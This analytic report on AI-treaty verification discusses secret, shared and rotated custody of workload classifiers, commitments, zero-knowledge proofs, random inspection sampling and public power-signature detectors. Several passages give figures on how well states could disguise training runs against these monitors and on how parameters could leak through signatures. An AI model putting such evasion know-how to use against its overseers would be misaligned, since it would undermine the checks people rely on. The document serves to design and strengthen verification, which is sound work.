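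Physical attack is the weak point. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists four devices on sale with the highest rating under the main American standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM model was broken. Petrie and Aarne still think a nation-state can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and O'Gara and colleagues list protection against state-level attackers among the open challenges.

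As with an agency's server, the risk is lower if the inspected state doesn't host the machine. It could sit in the jointly checked data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, with guards from each side watching it and each other. If the enclosure erased its keys because of a false alarm or because a party had deliberately bumped it, the holders could load their shares into a spare machine.

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, already uses a similar arrangement for its root key. Computers use this key to check that answers from the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, are genuine. ICANN keeps the key in hardware security modules. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, activating a module requires three of the seven smart cards issued for it. Volunteers from outside the organisation hold the cards, and two other people open the safes, one for the credentials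 and one for the modules. The key ceremonies usually take place four times a year.

Each module contains the whole root key, and the cards unlock its use but don't contain pieces of it. The quorum therefore protects against misuse, while secrecy depends on the module's casing, as it would for a sealed classifier machine. Unlike treaty parties, ICANN's volunteers also have no reason to want the key. A treaty could still copy ICANN's routine for replacing people. According to the list in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, ICANN replaced five of these officers between November 2023 and November 2025, and none of the changes required a new key.

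### Choosing how many must agree

If two rival states each hold a share of the secret and both shares are required, neither state can read the classifier without the other, but either can shut it down by refusing to take part. Giving an international agency a third required share makes theft even harder, because a state would need both of the other shares, but it also lets the agency shut the classifier down.

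The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body of the people who invent these schemes, used the all-must-agree rule in its 2025 election to fill seven posts. It ran the vote on Helios, an online voting system that keeps ballots encrypted. Three trustees each held part of the key, and all three had to take part in decrypting the result. The rule was meant to prevent any two trustees from colluding, according to the association's statement, which Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* quotes. One trustee irretrievably lost his key, and the association had to void the election. As heise online's *WTF* observes, these experts had considered collusion a much bigger risk than locking themselves out. The association reran the vote with a rule of two out of three, and Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results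 After Losing Decryption Key* reports that the trustee resigned.

Nobody doubted that the loss was an accident. Under a treaty, the other parties couldn't be sure whether a state had lost its share or was withholding it to avoid a verdict. The lost votes could be read only with that key, but treaty parties that had kept their recordings could train another classifier, with a gap in monitoring until it was ready.

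Requiring any two of three shares fixes this. If one holder loses its share or withdraws, the other two can still rebuild the secret or keep the monitor running. But each state already holds one share, so a state that obtains the agency's share has the whole secret. Against this theft, which matters most, two-of-three custody gives no more protection than having the agency hold the secret alone. It does protect against the agency, which can no longer read or misuse the classifier by itself, and against outsiders, who would have to steal two shares.

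More holders improve both secrecy and availability:

| Shares needed | Holders | Further shares a holder must obtain to read the secret | Lost or withheld shares the scheme survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | the two states | 1 | 0 |
| 3 of 3 | the two states and the agency | 2 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | the two states and the agency | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | the same, with two other states | 2 | 2 |
| 4 of 7 | the same, with four other states | 3 | 3 |

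The gains in the last two rows depend on the extra holders being independent. If one of them is an ally that will do whatever a rival asks, that rival effectively holds two shares, and under three of five it would need to steal only one more to reach the threshold.

The Clipper chip is the standard warning about splitting a secret between holders. In 1993 the US government proposed an encryption chip for telephones, with a copy of every chip's key kept for police and intelligence use. It split each key in two and gave the halves to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a division of the Treasury Department. Neither half was useful alone, but both agencies answered to the same president, and critics didn't accept them as separate holders. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories also found that users could keep the encryption while defeating the key-recovery feature, a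 weakness that splitting the keys did nothing to prevent. Few people ever bought the chip.

If the parties can't find four or five credible holders, the agency could split its own share among five officials of different nationalities, working in different cities, any three of whom could use it together. A rival state would then have to corrupt three officials instead of one to get the agency's share, and the treaty could keep its simple two-out-of-three rule. This looks like the best choice for two states and an agency, provided that the agency manages its internal split as seriously as the parties manage the outer one.

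The quorum can depend on the operation. Classifying a window of telemetry is routine, so two holders should be enough. Opening the parameters for a tribunal would end the classifier's useful life, so it is reasonable to require all the holders.

### Replacing a classifier when one party objects

A classifier goes out of date, so the parties have to agree on replacements as well as on custody. The DNS root key shows how slow this can be even when the parties cooperate. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, recount that ICANN postponed a change planned for October 2017 by a year because confusing signals suggested that some systems weren't ready. It made another key in 2023 but had to retire it because the modules that protected it were no longer supported. The current key dates from April 2024.

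ICANN (2026) announced in May that the new key would start signing on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the change went as planned, with some reports of affected systems still under review. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Two and a half years passed between making the new key and using it, mostly so that network operators worldwide could learn to recognise it. A treaty with a few classifier machines would not have to wait for so many operators, and its delays would come from the signatures.

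The FlexHEG proposals cover signatures in the most detail. States would share the authority to change the rules, which anyone could read. In the basic version by Aarne and Petrie, every change to the rules needs the signatures of all the approvers, which would probably be major states or groups of states. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, perhaps three months, and a chip without a valid version locks. A majority of approvers can extend the current version, so no single approver can threaten to lock the chips by refusing to sign the next one. Smaller states could form a bloc and act as a single approver.

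Requiring unanimity protects states from abusive rules. Aarne and Petrie point out that under majority voting, a coalition could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. They also warn that if extensions are easy, a state could publicly agree to a stricter version of the rules, secretly sign an extension of the old one and keep using it in some of its data centres. Tamper-proof hardware that numbers every signature in sequence might prevent this.

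Requiring unanimity also lets a state that has found a way to evade the classifier block an update, a problem that a sole agency avoids. The parties must then either extend the old version, which that state can evade, or let it expire and have no monitor. In the FlexHEG design, a deadlock hurts the state that causes it because its own chips lock along with everyone else's. A classifier that only monitors workloads carries no such penalty unless the treaty adds one, such as on-site inspections whenever there is no valid classifier.

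If any two of the three holders can approve a replacement, no holder has a veto, but one state and the agency could install a classifier tuned to raise alarms on the other state's chips. The parties could reduce both risks by dividing the decision. All of them would approve the training program, the rules for collecting recordings and the highest acceptable rate of false alarms on each party's declared work. Any two could then order a new classifier, as long as the sealed machine had trained it with that program and confirmed that it met the limits. A state that wanted to obstruct would have to do so when the parties approved the rules, before there was a broken classifier it wanted to keep in use.

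## The case for committing now and disclosing later

An agency or group of treaty parties that holds the classifier's parameters may not need to keep them secret for as long as the classifier is in use. A state can use stolen parameters only to disguise training that it hasn't run yet. If inspectors recorded last month's telemetry and nobody can alter the recording, the state can no longer disguise last month's training. The holder could therefore keep the parameters secret while it collects the evidence, then disclose them to everyone, including the states it was monitoring.

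Disclosing the parameters later would let an accused state check the classifier behind the accusation. But the holder might change the parameters before disclosing them. To rule this out, it can publish a value at the start, called a commitment, that fixes the parameters without revealing them.

### How a commitment works

The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. If the holder publishes the classifier's hash in December and the classifier in April, anyone can hash the April file and check whether the two hashes match.

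A commitment has to be binding, meaning the holder can't find a different classifier that matches it. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, finding any two files with the same hash takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need about ten trillion years.

A commitment also has to be hiding, which means that nobody can work out the secret from the published value. A plain hash often doesn't hide the secret. If the holder commits only to an alarm threshold between 0 and 0.999, to three decimal places, an inspected state can hash all 1,000 possible values and find the match in well under a second.

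The holder can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random number, to the file before hashing and keeping the salt secret until disclosure. With a salt of about 77 digits, the state would have to guess the salt as well as the threshold, which is infeasible. The holder needs a new salt for each hash. If it reused a salt with an unchanged classifier, the two hashes would match, and an evader who had stolen the old version would know it was still in use.

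### One cycle, from commitment to re-run

Suppose a treaty replaces its classifier every quarter. The cycle for January to March could work like this:

1. In December, the holder puts the parameters into one file, together with the rule for turning flagged windows into an alarm and the exact software, since a rounding difference can tip a borderline window. It adds a salt and sends the hash to every party, and the parties sign and date it.
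2. From 1 January, the sensors sign their readings and send them to two archives, one with the inspected state and one with the inspectors. Each archive carries the seals of both sides. Every hour, the two sides hash the new readings, compare the results and sign them, so neither can later change its copy without detection.
3. The holder runs the classifier and issues verdicts as the telemetry arrives. Each verdict includes the number of the commitment and the hash of the readings it covers.
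4. On 31 March the holder retires the classifier, and on 15 April it publishes the file and the salt.
5. Each party checks the file against December's hash and runs the classifier on the archived readings. The verdicts should all come out the same.

The chip counters that Rahman and Tajdari used are cheap to store. A million chips would produce about 280 terabytes in a quarter, which fits on a dozen large hard drives. Recomputing all of a quarter's verdicts within a week would take about 13 times the computing power that produced them, so some parties might check only one window in a hundred.

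Current probes like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used produce far too much data to archive in full, so an archive could keep only short clips. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current across 62 runs because an evasion can start and stop in the middle of declared work. Short clips could miss it, and a later re-run would not find it.

The last step also raises a privacy problem, because rivals would be reading each other's telemetry. A writer in War on the Rocks argues that a monitored state has to consider what an adversary could use future AI systems to infer from stored data, such as the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. A treaty could limit this by having rivals do their re-runs in a guarded room and take away only a list of mismatches. Each state could re-run the classifier freely on its own archive, since it has the most reason to suspect a false alarm there.

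Arms-control engineers have worked on a similar problem. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes the Red Box, which lets the host of an inspection review and redact sensor data while inspectors remain confident that the rest is authentic. A treaty on AI training would have to restrict redaction severely, or a state could redact the data from the hours when it was training.

### What the commitment prevents

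The main benefit of committing now is that nobody can secretly alter the criteria after seeing the evidence. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and an ally's chips score 0.65. Without a commitment, a friendly holder could claim that the threshold had always been 0.70. A hostile holder could lower it to 0.50 to catch a rival whose legitimate work scored 0.55. With a commitment, disclosure would reveal either change.

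The holder could still send out ten commitments for the same period and later open only the most convenient one. The treaty should therefore allow one numbered commitment per period and treat a failure to open it as a violation.

A commitment does not show that the classifier is accurate or that anyone used it. The hash will match even if the committed classifier misses most disguised training. The holder could also commit to one program and take the verdicts from another, or let a politician decide them. The re-run would expose this if the archive was complete, but perhaps three months after the verdicts had caused harm.

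### Forcing the holder to disclose

The holder might also refuse to publish the parameters in April. The parties could guard against this with time-lock encryption, which lets them store an encrypted copy that nobody can open before a set time.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed one method in 1996. To find the key, someone has to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus, and repeat with that remainder a set number of times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't speed up the process.

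With a modulus of 77 and a starting number of 2, repeated squaring gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on, reaching 16 after ten squarings. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power of 1,024. The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can replace 1,024 with its remainder after dividing by 6 × 10, which is 4. That gives 2⁴ = 16 immediately. A real puzzle uses a modulus hundreds of digits long, which nobody but its maker can factor.

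It is hard to predict how long these puzzles will take to solve because nobody knows how fast future computers will be. In 1999 Rivest published one he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary processor, and another team with specialised hardware was on course to do it in about two months. If treaty parties used such a puzzle, the state with the fastest hardware would get the classifier first, possibly while the others were still using it.

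A better method for a treaty relies on several independent organisations instead of computing speed. Each holds a share of a signing key, and together they sign the current date every day. Software can encrypt a file so that the signature for 15 April opens it. The file stays closed until enough organisations sign, so the parties have to trust that a quorum won't sign early. A network called drand already publishes signatures of this kind every few seconds.

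Either method needs a proof that the encrypted file contains the committed parameters, because otherwise the holder could encrypt meaningless data. Both methods also make disclosure hard to postpone, so if the replacement classifier isn't ready by 15 April, the old one's parameters become public anyway.

### What happened with test-ban stations

Delayed disclosure has a history in arms control. In the early 1970s, the American weapons lab Sandia was designing seismic stations to check Soviet compliance with a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviets would host the stations and wanted to read everything the equipment sent, in case the Americans used it to smuggle out other information. The Americans wanted to be sure the Soviets hadn't replaced the data.

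In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, the Sandia mathematician Gustavus Simmons describes the solution that he, Stewart and Stokes found in 1972. The station would send its data unencrypted, followed by an authenticator, a short code computed from all the data and a secret key. The Soviets could read the data immediately. The Americans would give them the key afterwards, so that they could recompute the authenticator and confirm that it contained no hidden message. To cheat, either side would have had to solve the same hard problem of finding a key that linked particular data to a particular authenticator.

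The Soviets would still have had to trust the Americans until the key arrived. Simmons (1985) points out in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that this could be an unacceptable risk for a long message. Using a new key for each short block of data would have cut the wait to about one satellite round trip.

This is close to what a classifier treaty would need. Secrecy protects the monitor while the evidence comes in, and disclosure protects the host against a monitor that abuses the secret. But a disclosed classifier gives an evader some help against its successor, while an old session key needn't reveal anything useful about the next one. Releasing a classifier within seconds, as was done with the key, would therefore do harm.

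Public-key cryptography later removed the need to wait. The Americans could keep the signing key and give the Soviets the checking key in advance. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended this approach for multilateral monitoring. According to Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), the test-ban network also compares each station's signals with those of the others and has intrusion switches on its equipment vaults.

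Simmons found that a sender could hide a message even then. If two different encrypted messages decrypt to the same correct reading, the sender can convey an extra bit by choosing between them. In two digital signature schemes he examined, the signatures could carry as much hidden information as the open message contained.

A machine that signs a classifier's verdicts would have the same problem, since someone who tampered with its software could hide the parameters in the signatures. If each signature concealed 256 bits, a classifier with 400 trees, 255 tests per tree and 40 bits per test would leak completely after about 16,000 verdicts. The parties can close this channel by choosing a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message.

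The Americans knew the stations' secret key, so they could have forged incriminating data themselves. That didn't matter if they planned to respond alone, for instance by leaving the treaty, because they only had to convince themselves. But if they took the evidence to the United Nations, the Soviets could call it a forgery.

Simmons proposed that the host, the monitor and an arbiter each build a signing device with its own secret key, and that the data pass through all three devices. No party could then forge data alone, and the host couldn't disown a message by publishing its own key. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, his 1988 paper, calls this a complete technical solution after nearly two decades of work. The same arrangement would suit the sensors in an AI treaty, but it would prove only that the telemetry is genuine, and the verdict would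 still depend on a classifier that the arbiter can't see.

### Proving an accusation before the disclosure date

If the classifier raises an alarm on 10 January and the accused state denies that it was training anything, waiting until 15 April for the proof could give the state time to finish the training run. Publishing the parameters in January would settle the argument, but it would leave the monitor without a secret classifier until the holder had a replacement. It would also let a state obtain the parameters by tripping the alarm on purpose with a harmless workload and demanding proof.

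The parties could agree that an alarm justifies only an inspection, so it doesn't have to be convincing by itself. They could also show the parameters to a small panel of arbiters, though each arbiter is another person who might leak them.

The holder could also commit to several classifiers in December and keep some in reserve. In a dispute, it would run a reserve classifier on the archived telemetry and publish that one instead of the main one. If the reserve raised the same alarm, the main classifier could stay secret. The reserve would need different training recordings and perhaps different features, or publishing it would reveal too much about the main one.

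The holder could also open only part of the commitment. Working from the bottom of each tree up, it would hash every test together with a salt and the hashes of the two branches below it, until one hash covered the whole tree. To justify a verdict on one window, it would reveal only the tests applied to that window and the hashes of the branches not taken. In a forest of 400 trees with eight levels of tests each, that is 3,200 tests out of 102,000, or about 3%.

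Even a small disclosure would reveal the tests that caught the accused state's own workload, which are probably the ones it would most like to see. An accusation resting on hundreds of windows would reveal many more tests.

### Proving a verdict without showing the classifier

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the holder would prove that it knows a classifier and a salt matching the December hash, and that this classifier gives the announced verdict on the archived telemetry.

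*The Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), a law review article, uses graph colouring as one of its illustrations, and a map works the same way. Suppose a prover claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, but doesn't want to show the colouring. The prover randomly swaps the three colours around and makes a separate commitment to each country's colour. The checker chooses one border, and the prover opens the commitments for the two countries on either side.

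If the colours differ, the checker learns nothing about the original colouring, because after the swap any pair of different colours was equally likely. If the colouring has a mistake on a map with 1,000 borders, the checker has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it in each round. After 10,000 rounds with new swaps, a false claim has at most about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving. Any claim that a computer can check, including one about a classifier, can be converted into a colouring problem of this kind, although modern systems use much faster methods.

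In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed applying these tools to automated decisions by governments and companies, such as which taxpayers to audit or whom to give a visa. People who know an audit rule can arrange to avoid it, just as they could with a workload classifier. The abstract of a related talk, *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, describes a protocol that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to create a public log, which anyone could use to check that all the decisions followed the same policy.

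The obstacle is the computation needed to make the proof. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of research on proving how someone trained a model, modern proofs can be small and quick to check but still take a lot of computation to produce. The researchers had not yet scaled their method beyond logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model than a random forest.

Nobody seems to have published proof timings for a workload classifier, but a 2020 paper by Jiaheng Zhang, Zhiyong Fang, Yupeng Zhang and Dawn Song allows a rough estimate. They proved the accuracy of a decision tree with 1,029 nodes on 5,000 samples in 250 seconds, or 0.05 seconds per sample. At that speed, a forest of 400 such trees would take 20 seconds per window.

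| What the holder proves | Windows | Time on one such machine |
|---|---|---|
| One window from one chip | 1 | 20 seconds |
| One day of one chip | 2,880 | 16 hours |
| One hour of 100 chips | 12,000 | just under 3 days |

Proving every verdict on a million chips as it is issued would take roughly 670,000 machines. Proving only the disputed alarms looks feasible, and newer proof systems have probably reduced the computation needed. The estimate leaves out turning raw readings into features, but the parties could avoid proving that step by publishing the feature definitions, since the accused state has its own telemetry and can calculate the features itself.

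If several parties hold the classifier in shares, they would have to produce the proof together by secure multiparty computation, which would be slower than a single holder producing it. In either case, a valid proof shows only that the committed classifier reached the verdict, not that the verdict is correct.

Still, zero-knowledge proofs that took little compute would remove much of the reason for disclosing the parameters on a schedule, just as public-key signatures removed much of the reason for scheduled disclosure at the seismic stations. Until such proofs exist, the parties could use the current ones for urgent disputes and routine disclosure for everything else.

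### Testing old recordings with new methods

The archive would also allow retesting, which might repair some of the damage from a leak. Olympic drug testers have retested athletes' stored samples for years.

For the London 2012 Games, the International Testing Agency (2022), which runs anti-doping programmes for sports bodies, re-analysed 2,727 stored samples and found 73 violations. The International Olympic Committee withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. Laboratories found most of the violations using an anabolic steroid detection method they didn't have in 2012. They retested for substances that were prohibited in 2012, so the rule they applied hadn't changed.

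The latest cases come from Rio 2016. Associated Press' *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests from 2016* (2026) reports seven new positives, including a weightlifting bronze medallist, bringing the total to ten. Dennews' *Откриха анаболи в пробата на Ивет Лалова от Олимпийските игри*, a Bulgarian news report, says that laboratories had reported all seven samples as negative in 2016 and that each athlete could request analysis of the B-sample, a second portion that the laboratory keeps sealed. The inspected state's own sealed copy of the telemetry would serve a similar purpose.

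These cases can take a long time to settle. On 20 October 2026, the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov* announced that a sports court had confirmed one of the Rio violations, more than ten years after the wrestler gave his sample. That would be far too slow for AI training, because Olympic officials can still take back a medal after ten years, but a state could have been using a prohibited model all that time.

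Retesting also weakens the protection that a commitment gives, because someone who builds a new classifier after seeing the telemetry could design it to incriminate a particular state. The holder should therefore commit to the new classifier before a joint random draw selects the recordings to retest. The testing agency picked its London samples partly by the doping risk in particular sports and countries, and rival governments would be unlikely to accept that method. The holder should also publish how often the new classifier wrongly flags recordings of permitted work.

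The parties would also have to decide how long to keep the recordings. Olympic samples stay available for up to ten years, and the IOC says a statute of limitations ended the retesting of samples from Beijing 2008. Ten years of counter data from a million chips would take up about 11 petabytes, which is manageable, but states may not want rivals to have ten years to study it. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system that prevents back-dating and makes deletion accountable. A treaty could use something similar to show that both sides had deleted their archives on the agreed date, though no cryptography can prove that nobody kept a copy.

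## The case for a public method with short-lived secrets

Rival states could also publish the classifier's features, trees and alarm threshold in the treaty before monitoring starts. Inspectors would keep secret only which chips they will check and when. A stolen schedule is useless once the checks are over, and inspectors can draw a new one every day.

### Why rivals may insist on reading the detector

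A government that could face inspections or sanctions because of a program's verdicts will want to read the program and run it in its own data centres before it signs the treaty. Its rivals will want the same. Every inspected state will then have white-box access from the first day, without espionage. Rahman and Tajdari call this case a disaster, but here it is the normal one, so designers have to build a detector that works despite that access.

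Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, made a similar argument about military ciphers in 1883. He wrote that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can change its key overnight, but redesigning its cipher takes longer.

Publishing a classifier also lets outside researchers look for weaknesses, while an agency that hides its classifier has only its own staff to do so. Rahman and Tajdari released their classifier and invited other researchers to defeat it, and Gargiulo and Kulp released all 1,610 of their recordings.

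A cipher with a published design still protects the message because nobody can guess a good key, but a secret schedule just prevents a state from behaving well only when it is checked. A state that has the detector can test disguises on its own chips until it finds one that works every time, and then 150 surprise checks will produce 150 clean results. A public detector therefore has to look for something that a training run can't eliminate without a heavy penalty.

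### A detector that the operator already knows

Kimpson and colleagues tested how well a published detector could work. They assume that the operator knows "the detector, its parameters, its threshold, and the meter specification". The inspectors own a power meter on the building's supply, and the operator controls everything behind it. The only secret is the random noise in the meter's readings, which the operator can't know.

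There isn't much to steal in any case. A forest of 400 trees can easily contain 100,000 tests, while this detector has a handful of settings. It looks for a training cluster's once-a-second power cycle:

1. The program cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies compared with the median for that frame, on a logarithmic scale.
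3. It picks one frequency per frame to make the total strength as high as possible, but subtracts a point for every step up or down between one frame and the next.
4. It divides the total by 36 and raises an alarm if the result is above about 0.91.

The subtraction matters because the cycle of a real training run drifts. Every training step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat. A path that bends gradually can follow the drift and still score high. Inference has no steady cycle to follow, and one simulated inference recording scored 0.73.

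On simulated power data, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, and it gave false alarms on 1% of recordings without a large training run. A simpler test, which looks for a cycle at one fixed frequency, caught 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of runs whose cycle drifted moderately. A meter that takes two readings a second is enough for the detector.

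Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the detector still caught at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. A further variant, the strongest they found, got 73% of five-minute recordings past the detector. Real training runs last for weeks, though, so inspectors can combine weak evidence from many recordings.

They do this with a running total that starts at 1. If a fraction *p* of harmless recordings would score at least as high as the latest one, they multiply the total by 1/(2√*p*). A recording in the top 1% multiplies it by 5, and one in the middle multiplies it by about 0.7. Five top-1% recordings in a row would bring the total to 3,125, and the alarm sounds at 1,000. Under harmless work the total tends to shrink, and a theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939 limits the chance of it ever reaching 1,000 to one in a thousand, however long the inspectors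 watch. (The theorem needs the recordings to be independent, which a real building might not provide.)

| | Strongest disguise | Next strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute recordings missed | 73% | 55% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 75% | 100% |
| Runs caught within a day | 87% | 100% |
| Extra computing needed to train equally well | 93% | 267% |

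The 87% probably overstates how well the detector would work against an operator who knows it. For 25 of the 200 runs with the strongest disguise, the total didn't grow on average, so this test wouldn't catch them in a month either. Whether a run was among those 25 depended on its timing, which an operator who knows the detector wouldn't have to leave to chance.

How much hiding slows training is therefore the better guide against a determined state. With a 93% penalty, a state would get about half as much training out of its chips as an honest operator, and a treaty could allow for that when it sets limits on chip numbers. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the penalty to 81% by tuning the training separately for the disguise. But they measured the penalty on a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. They also caution that an untried disguise might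 do better. And a government that thinks secret training would give it a decisive lead might willingly use twice the computing power.

The simulation's training runs follow published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to invent its inference workload and haven't checked it against real traces. The detector also responds to any regular cycle, so a bulk inference job or a chip's power management could set it off. Inspectors could keep a list of each building's harmless cycles, but an operator who saw the list could exploit it, so even this very open design might have one file worth keeping secret.

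### Checks that nobody can predict

The building's meter runs all the time, but more detailed measurements take up too much storage to collect everywhere, so inspectors have to sample.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sums up the idea as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". Devices on the network cables of a group of AI servers hash all incoming and outgoing data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a guarded room inside the data centre, where computers that each side trusts rerun the work and compare results. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a similar design,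 in which the operator has to show that a randomly chosen output is what a permitted computation would have produced.

These systems don't use a workload classifier. Cankaya doubts that a treaty could rely on a rough measure such as the split between training and inference, and wants evidence that identifies each piece of work. But the same sampling arithmetic applies to power recordings.

Suppose the inspectors divide about six weeks into 1,000 one-hour slots, and a state secretly trains in 20 of them. The inspectors check 50 slots at random, and the state escapes only if they check none of its 20. The first of those has a 950 in 1,000 chance of going unchecked, the next has a 949 in 999 chance, and so on down to 931 in 981 for the last. Multiplying these chances gives 0.355, so the inspectors catch the state about 64.5% of the time. With 150 checks, they catch it about 96% of the time.

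If the state steals the whole schedule, it can train in slots that aren't on it and the inspectors will catch nothing. If it learns only 25 of the 50 slots, the inspectors still have a 41% chance of catching it. Unlike the damage from a leaked classifier, the damage from a leaked schedule is proportional to how much leaked and ends when the six weeks do.

The number of random checks needed to find a violation depends on how common the violation is, and hardly at all on the number of chips. Cankaya uses the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for the chance that *n* random checks find a violation affecting a fraction *p* of the total. A 95% chance takes about 300 checks if the violation affects 1% of the total, and about 3,000 if it affects 0.1%. A secret training run on 10,000 of a state's million chips would affect 1% of them, so ten checks a day would probably find it within a month.

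Slow methods of checking also become practical. Cankaya estimates that 100 chips could produce zero-knowledge proofs for about 11,000 requests a day, out of the 17 billion that a fleet of 200,000 chips might serve. If none of the proofs failed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules.

All of this assumes that a check recognises every violation it lands on. If the detector recognises only half of them, 50 checks catch the state in the earlier example about 40% of the time instead of 64.5%. The detector might recognise even fewer from short recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that each of their five-second training recordings contained at least one complete optimizer update, but a random five seconds from a large run might not.

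False alarms are probably the bigger difficulty. With the 3% false-alarm rate from the chip-counter experiment, 50 checks would produce 1.5 false flags on average but cover only one slot of real training. A single flag would therefore justify only a closer look. Cankaya worries that a state could pass off real violations as malfunctions if it knew that malfunctions were common.

The checks don't have to be perfect to deter a state that wants to avoid detection. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, whose work Cankaya draws on, call such a party a covert adversary. It will refrain from cheating if the chance of being caught, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, is greater than the gain. If the chance is 64.5%, the loss has to be more than 1.55 times the gain, and if it is 40%, more than 2.5 times. The inspectors control the chance of detection, while the loss depends on what the other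 parties are prepared to do to a violator.

### Drawing lots with a rival

In Cankaya's system, the inspectors choose the 50 slots. An inspected state might suspect that its rival is picking the chips it most wants to spy on, but if the state helped to choose, it would learn the schedule.

In 1981 the computer scientist Manuel Blum described how two people who don't trust each other can toss a coin by telephone. Two states can choose a slot the same way. State A picks a number below 1,000, say 412, and state B picks 873. Each commits to its number by sending the other a salted hash of it. Then both reveal their numbers and add them to get 1,285, which wraps around at 1,000 to give slot 285. Neither state could steer the result, because each fixed its number before it saw the other's. In practice the numbers would be much longer, and a program would expand the total into a full schedule.

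The flaw is that one party has to reveal last. If A reveals first, B can work out the result of the draw before revealing anything. If B was training in slot 285, it can blame a network fault and ask for another draw. If B can refuse once without penalty, the chance of catching it in the earlier example falls from 64.5% to 42%. If it can refuse twice, the chance falls to 27%.

Cleve's 1986 proof, which also ruled out perfectly fair verdicts from a two-party computation, means that two states can't remove this flaw completely by mathematics. They can make exploiting it unattractive by treating a refusal as a failed check or by making the inspected state reveal its number first. With more than two parties, each could split its number into shares and give them to the others beforehand, so that they could recover the number if that party refused to reveal it.

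Both states know the schedule as soon as they reveal their numbers, so the draw has to come after the evidence is fixed. A current probe like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used could do this with a sealed memory of about 1.2 gigabytes that always holds the last minute of readings. Once the minute was over, the states would draw a number, and the device would keep the five seconds that number selected and erase the rest.

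For a visit or a live measurement, one number can stay secret for longer. A commits to 412, and then B announces 873 openly. A now knows the slot is 285 but didn't choose it, and B can't work it out. After the check, A reveals 412 so that B can confirm the slot. Someone who steals A's number learns only that day's schedule, because A will have a new number the next day.

The parties could also take their random numbers from a beacon, a public service that publishes a new one at regular intervals. The American standards agency, NIST, runs one that publishes every minute, though a rival of the United States is unlikely to want to rely on it alone. The drand network is a better fit because any large enough group of its members produces the same value, so a member can't change the result by dropping out. A treaty could specify that the value published at noon decides which of the morning's recordings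 the inspectors open.

A large enough group of drand's members could still compute a value early and leak it. To guard against that, the states could reveal numbers of their own shortly before noon and add them to the beacon's value. Withholding a number wouldn't help a state that didn't yet know what the beacon would publish.

### Replacing secret parameters before a leak pays off

A treaty could keep the classifier's parameters secret but rotate them, replacing them so often that a stolen copy soon goes out of date.

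If the parties change the secret parameters every quarter, a thief who steals them at a random moment has about 45 days on average before the next change. With weekly changes, the thief has three and a half days on average. Rahman and Tajdari's whole experiment, including both sides' work, took about 117 GPU-hours. A government with its own data centres could probably adapt a disguise to a stolen classifier in days, so quarterly changes look too slow to prevent this. Weekly changes might be fast enough, but any approvals by the parties would then have to be weekly too.

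If the classifier were replaced weekly, a nine-week training run would have to evade nine versions. The nearest evidence on how well a replacement works comes from Rahman and Tajdari, whose retrained classifier caught 43–87% of the white-box strategies left out of its training. Suppose each version misses the run 57% of the time, the worst case in that range. If the misses were independent, the run would evade all nine versions about 0.6% of the time. If all nine had the same blind spot, it would evade them 57% of the time, so rotation helps very little unless the versions have different blind spots.

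The holder should rotate the secret parameters early after events such as a suspected theft, the resignation of someone with access, a dispute in which the holder had to show part of the classifier, or a drop in detection when the holder's own staff try to evade it. A state whose workloads always score just below the alarm threshold is also a warning sign. Scheduled rotation still has to be the main protection, because a competent thief won't be noticed and each ordinary verdict reveals a little about the parameters.

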